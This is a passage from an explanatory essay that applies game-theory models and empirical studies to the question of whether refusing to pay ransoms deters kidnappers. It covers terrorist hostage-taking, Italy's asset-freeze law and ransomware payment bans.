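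In this model, better policing raises the ransom demand but makes kidnapping less attractive. If *q* rises to 50%, the demand rises to 600, because the family is willing to pay more when it is more likely to get the money back. The kidnapper still keeps only 300 on average but is now twice as likely to be arrested, so kidnapping is worthwhile only if being arrested is less bad for the kidnapper than losing 600.

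Like the target in the standard game, the family would be safe if it could commit in advance to offering nothing, but in Selten's model it has no way to do so.

Selten assumed that killing the hostage doesn't change a kidnapper's chance of being caught. Iqbal and colleagues show that killing the hostage could become rational if the police were more likely to catch kidnappers who release their hostages, perhaps because a freed hostage can describe them. Prison sentences can have a similar effect. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (2015), Detotto, McCannon and Vannini studied kidnappings in Italy between 1960 and 2012. Hostage deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, which brought it closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalty for murder too.

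### When a pledge never to negotiate should work

Governments can make public pledges more easily than families can. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how often terrorists fail to seize anyone. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government learns how damaging refusal would be, which depends on who the hostages are, and then chooses whether to give in.

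Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four conditions that the pledge needs in order to work, and consider all of them doubtful in practice:

- **The terrorists believe the pledge.** They have reasons not to. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages, despite its policy of making no concessions.
- **The government knows in advance what refusing will cost.** Israel also had a policy of not negotiating, but was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.
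- **The terrorists gain only if the government gives in.** Some also want publicity or martyrdom, which they can get from a refusal.
- **Protection is good enough to stop them from taking hostages.** It seldom is.

A constitutional amendment, or a severe punishment for officials who give in, could help with the first two problems by making it harder for a government to break its word, but it would not help with the third. Suppose that terrorists seize a hostage in 80% of attempts, that the publicity is worth 2 to them even if the government refuses, and that they lose 5 when an attempt fails. They gain an average of 0.6 per attempt without any concession. In the first section's formula, the threatener's loss from a refusal is then negative, so the threat is worth making even if the target is certain to refuse.

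### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

The American policy of refusing concessions to terrorists dates from March 1973, when the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a reporter at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018) explains in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for RAND, that Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

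By 2012 a senior Treasury official had said that kidnappers preferred not to take American or British hostages, almost certainly because they knew they wouldn't get a ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this idea in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* by comparing the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay. The table gives the share of kidnappings in which kidnappers obtained a concession.

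| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries said to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Their statistical model identifies dates when the usual rate of kidnapping changed, and estimates how much earlier successes by kidnappers contributed to later kidnappings. These successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. In a university news release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler summarized the result as roughly one more kidnapping for each hostage a government buys back. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an earlier estimate of two to three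 more.

This is the best evidence that concessions encourage kidnappers, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A terrorist group that is growing stronger will probably win more concessions and also kidnap more people, even if neither causes the other. Location also affects who gets kidnapped. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found Europeans easier to seize than Americans or Britons. The table also shows that the difference in how often kidnappers got something wasn't very large. They did in about one American case in nine, and in fewer than one in four cases from the countries with a reputation for paying.

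Simple counts of hostages seem to contradict Brandt and colleagues. In a database of terrorist incidents, Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than for any other Western country he compared. Britain, which also refuses concessions, came second with 149, ahead of France with 143 and Germany with 108. There was no clear drop after 1973, though an average of eight cases a year is too few to show much. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington think tank New America, used a broader database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

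But these counts don't adjust for how many people from each country were within reach of kidnappers. If several times as many Americans as Italians work in dangerous places, each American could be safer than each Italian even though kidnappers take more Americans. Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, and claimed only that paying would make things worse. So both findings could be right.

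### Why kidnappers may not notice a refuser

A pledge not to pay can deter kidnappers only if they take it into account when choosing a victim. In war zones, they often seize whichever foreigner they can, and criminal gangs sell hostages to terrorist groups. Jenkins reports that a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality.

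Even a kidnapper who wanted to avoid hostages no one would pay for would have trouble identifying them. The American pledge covers only the American government. Families and employers can still pay, and other governments have released prisoners in exchange for American hostages. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings that Jenkins counted, and most of them seem to have been criminals looking for cash, who wouldn't care whether it came from the State Department or an oil company.

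Secret payments also make it hard to tell which cases were real refusals. In 1971 the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped the British ambassador and held him for eight months. They released him without getting any prisoners in return, and people saw the outcome as a victory for refusing concessions. But in 2002 a British newspaper reported that the Tupamaros had received £42,000 in a secret deal. If the report is right, the case deterred nobody who knew about the payment.

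### Fewer kidnappings or different victims

Refusal can also lead kidnappers to choose other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives instead of officials. They first asked companies to give food to the poor, and later demanded cash. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. According to Jenkins, the Argentine groups could get $1 million from a single kidnapping, while the Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

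Sandler and Arce describe a similar shift after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, when terrorists immediately turned from hijacking to kidnapping. A government that wants to protect only its own officials or citizens may be satisfied with such a shift, but it doesn't mean fewer victims overall. The estimates by Brandt and colleagues don't show whether kidnappers who were deterred from taking Americans took other people instead.

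Kidnapping seems to depend more on what happens to the kidnappers than on whether anyone pays them. When guerrillas kidnapped diplomats in Brazil, the government gave in, and the number of prisoners it released rose from 15 for the American ambassador in 1969 to 70 for the Swiss ambassador in 1970. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina refused to make concessions, though companies in Argentina paid. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, after their governments had crushed the guerrillas with arbitrary arrests and torture.

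The United States got a similar result at home by arresting kidnappers. Families there usually pay, and the FBI uses the negotiations to find the kidnappers. Jenkins reports that arrest rates approached 100% and that ransom kidnapping became rare. Kidnappers can expect a family to pay but have little hope of keeping the money. This fits Selten's model, in which even a family that always pays is safe if arrest is likely enough and bad enough for the kidnapper.

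Refusal may work better when hostage-takers can't escape. HSToday's *A 50 Year Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* contrasts kidnappers, who can kill a hostage and disappear if a government refuses, with terrorists who have seized an embassy and are surrounded by police. Embassy takeovers declined as governments became more resistant to demands, which encouraged the belief that refusal deters hostage-taking. But embassies were also becoming more heavily fortified, so it's hard to know how much of the decline was due to refusal.

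Even the prospect of death doesn't deter some kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings. They attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

### What refusal cost the hostages

Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms fare much worse. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union outside Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity.

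The pledge is only one reason. The United States was at war with many of these groups, which had other motives for killing Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6%, although the British government had the same policy towards both. Some of that difference may be due to private ransoms, which were more common outside the Middle East. French hostages died more often after France resolved in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after a failed raid that year. But several of the deaths resulted from rescue attempts or from reprisals for them, so they don't show the effect of refusing to pay on its own.

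Jihadist groups did not free 75% of their American hostages, compared with 19% of those from the European Union. If the whole difference were due to policy, a rough calculation suggests that refusing to pay would have to prevent about three in four kidnappings just to keep the number of unfreed hostages from rising. The highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues is that there are 87% more kidnappings when kidnappers succeed, which implies that refusing prevents about 47%. In that case, refusing leaves fewer people unfreed only if policy accounts for less than about 30% of the difference.

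This leaves out the ordeal of captivity, which people avoid if a policy of refusal keeps them from being kidnapped. It also leaves out what terrorists do with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. He considers keeping that money from terrorists a good reason to refuse even if refusal doesn't deter kidnappers, although New America points out that ransoms for Westerners were only a minor source of income for the Islamic State.

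### Italy freezes the family's money

In 1991 Italy tried to make refusal compulsory with a law that required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim's family and restricted kidnapping insurance. A freeze should be more convincing than a pledge not to pay, because even a family desperate to pay can't get at its money. It also applies to every family, so kidnappers don't have to work out which ones would refuse.

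Kidnappings did almost disappear, but most of the decline came before the law that many people credited for it, as *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, shows. Of 688 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1968 and 2012, 511 took place from 1974 to 1984, an average of 46 a year. Only 102 took place from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year, and very few after that.

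The policy's start date is also not entirely clear. According to a bill in the Italian Senate, some magistrates were already freezing relatives' assets before 1991, relying on a general duty to stop crimes from having further consequences. These early freezes might have contributed to the decline, but while freezes were discretionary, kidnappers could still hope for a lenient magistrate.

Meanwhile, kidnappers were finding better ways to make money. Several historians think the 'Ndrangheta used ransoms to buy its way into the international drug trade, which proved safer and more profitable. Barbieri and Mete accept that the law and the drug trade played a part, but think politics and policing mattered more. After the Red Brigades murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978, political parties came under growing pressure to protect hostages' lives. The last kidnappers could exploit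 this pressure on a weak government as well as the family's fear, and freezing the family's bank account did nothing to prevent that.

Families could also try to get around the law by not telling the police about a kidnapping, so some of the drop in recorded cases after 1991 may be due to underreporting. Jenkins says Italy's measures against ransoms had little apparent effect on kidnapping. But Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though they warn that it may also affect how long hostages are held and how many die.

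Some evidence suggests that freezing a family's assets shortens captivity. Detotto and colleagues (2012) studied 134 people who survived being kidnapped for ransom in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. Their captivity lasted just under two months on average and 325 days at most. In the study's model, a kidnapper keeps waiting as long as the family's offer is rising fast enough to justify another day's risk of being caught. A freeze stops the family from selling property to raise more money, so the kidnapper has less reason to wait. Kidnappings were significantly shorter under the 1991 asset-freeze law, whereas the recent rate of arrests and convictions made no significant difference.

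However, the study left out 28 victims who died, because it measured how long survivors were held. If the freeze led some kidnappers to give up and kill their hostages, those cases would not appear in the results. The shorter captivity among survivors therefore doesn't show that the law made hostages safer.

### Ransomware

In *To pay or not* (2019), Edward Cartwright, Julio Hernandez Castro and Anna Cartwright adapt the models of Selten and of Lapan and Sandler to ransomware. Selten's model helps explain how much criminals should demand, and Lapan and Sandler's helps explain how far precautions such as backups discourage them. In both models, one victim's choices affect others. Paying makes the crime more profitable and keeping good backups makes it less so, but a company has little reason to consider these effects on strangers. The researchers see this as an argument for governments to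 intervene.

Refusing to pay deters ransomware attacks less than it deters kidnapping, because the criminals lose little when an attack fails. They have no hostage to feed or guard, and can work from a country that won't arrest them. If an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $400,000, attacking is profitable as long as more than 2.5% of victims pay. Many gangs also steal data before locking it, which gives them something to sell or publish if the victim restores its files from a backup.

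Some governments have nevertheless banned payments by public bodies. In 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to pass such a law, which prohibits state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with attackers who have encrypted their data. Florida followed in 2022 with a ban covering state agencies, counties and municipalities. In July 2025 the British government said it would go ahead with a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and energy suppliers. Other victims would have to notify the authorities before paying.

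These bans are more believable than a promise not to pay, since an official who paid would be breaking the law. But they help only if attackers know about them and check whom they are attacking. A gang that sends thousands of infected emails, or breaks in wherever it finds a flaw in common software, may not learn that it is attacking a Florida county until most of the work is done. By then it loses little by making a demand anyway. A gang that chooses its victims can switch from a county government to a private company, just as Argentina's guerrillas switched from officials to executives.

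Attacks on public bodies in both states have continued. In 2024 a gang called RansomHub stole data from Florida's health department and published it after the state did not pay. One case can't show whether the ban prevented other attacks. To find out, researchers would need to compare attacks on public bodies in states with and without bans, and check whether attacks on private companies increased. Published lists of victims are poor data for this comparison because gangs mostly name those who haven't paid.

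Most figures on ransomware payments come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers on behalf of victims, reported that 85% of its clients' cases ended in payment in early 2019, but only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, put total ransomware payments at $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Yet gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in 2023.

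Victims who hire a negotiator may not be typical, and some of the extra listings were exaggerated or recycled. Still, it seems that attackers' income can fall sharply without attacks becoming less frequent. Using the figures from the example above, an attack would bring in an average of $340,000 if 85% of victims paid and $92,000 if 23% did. Both are far more than the $10,000 an attack costs, so a gang would still profit by continuing, and might attack more victims to make up for the lost income.
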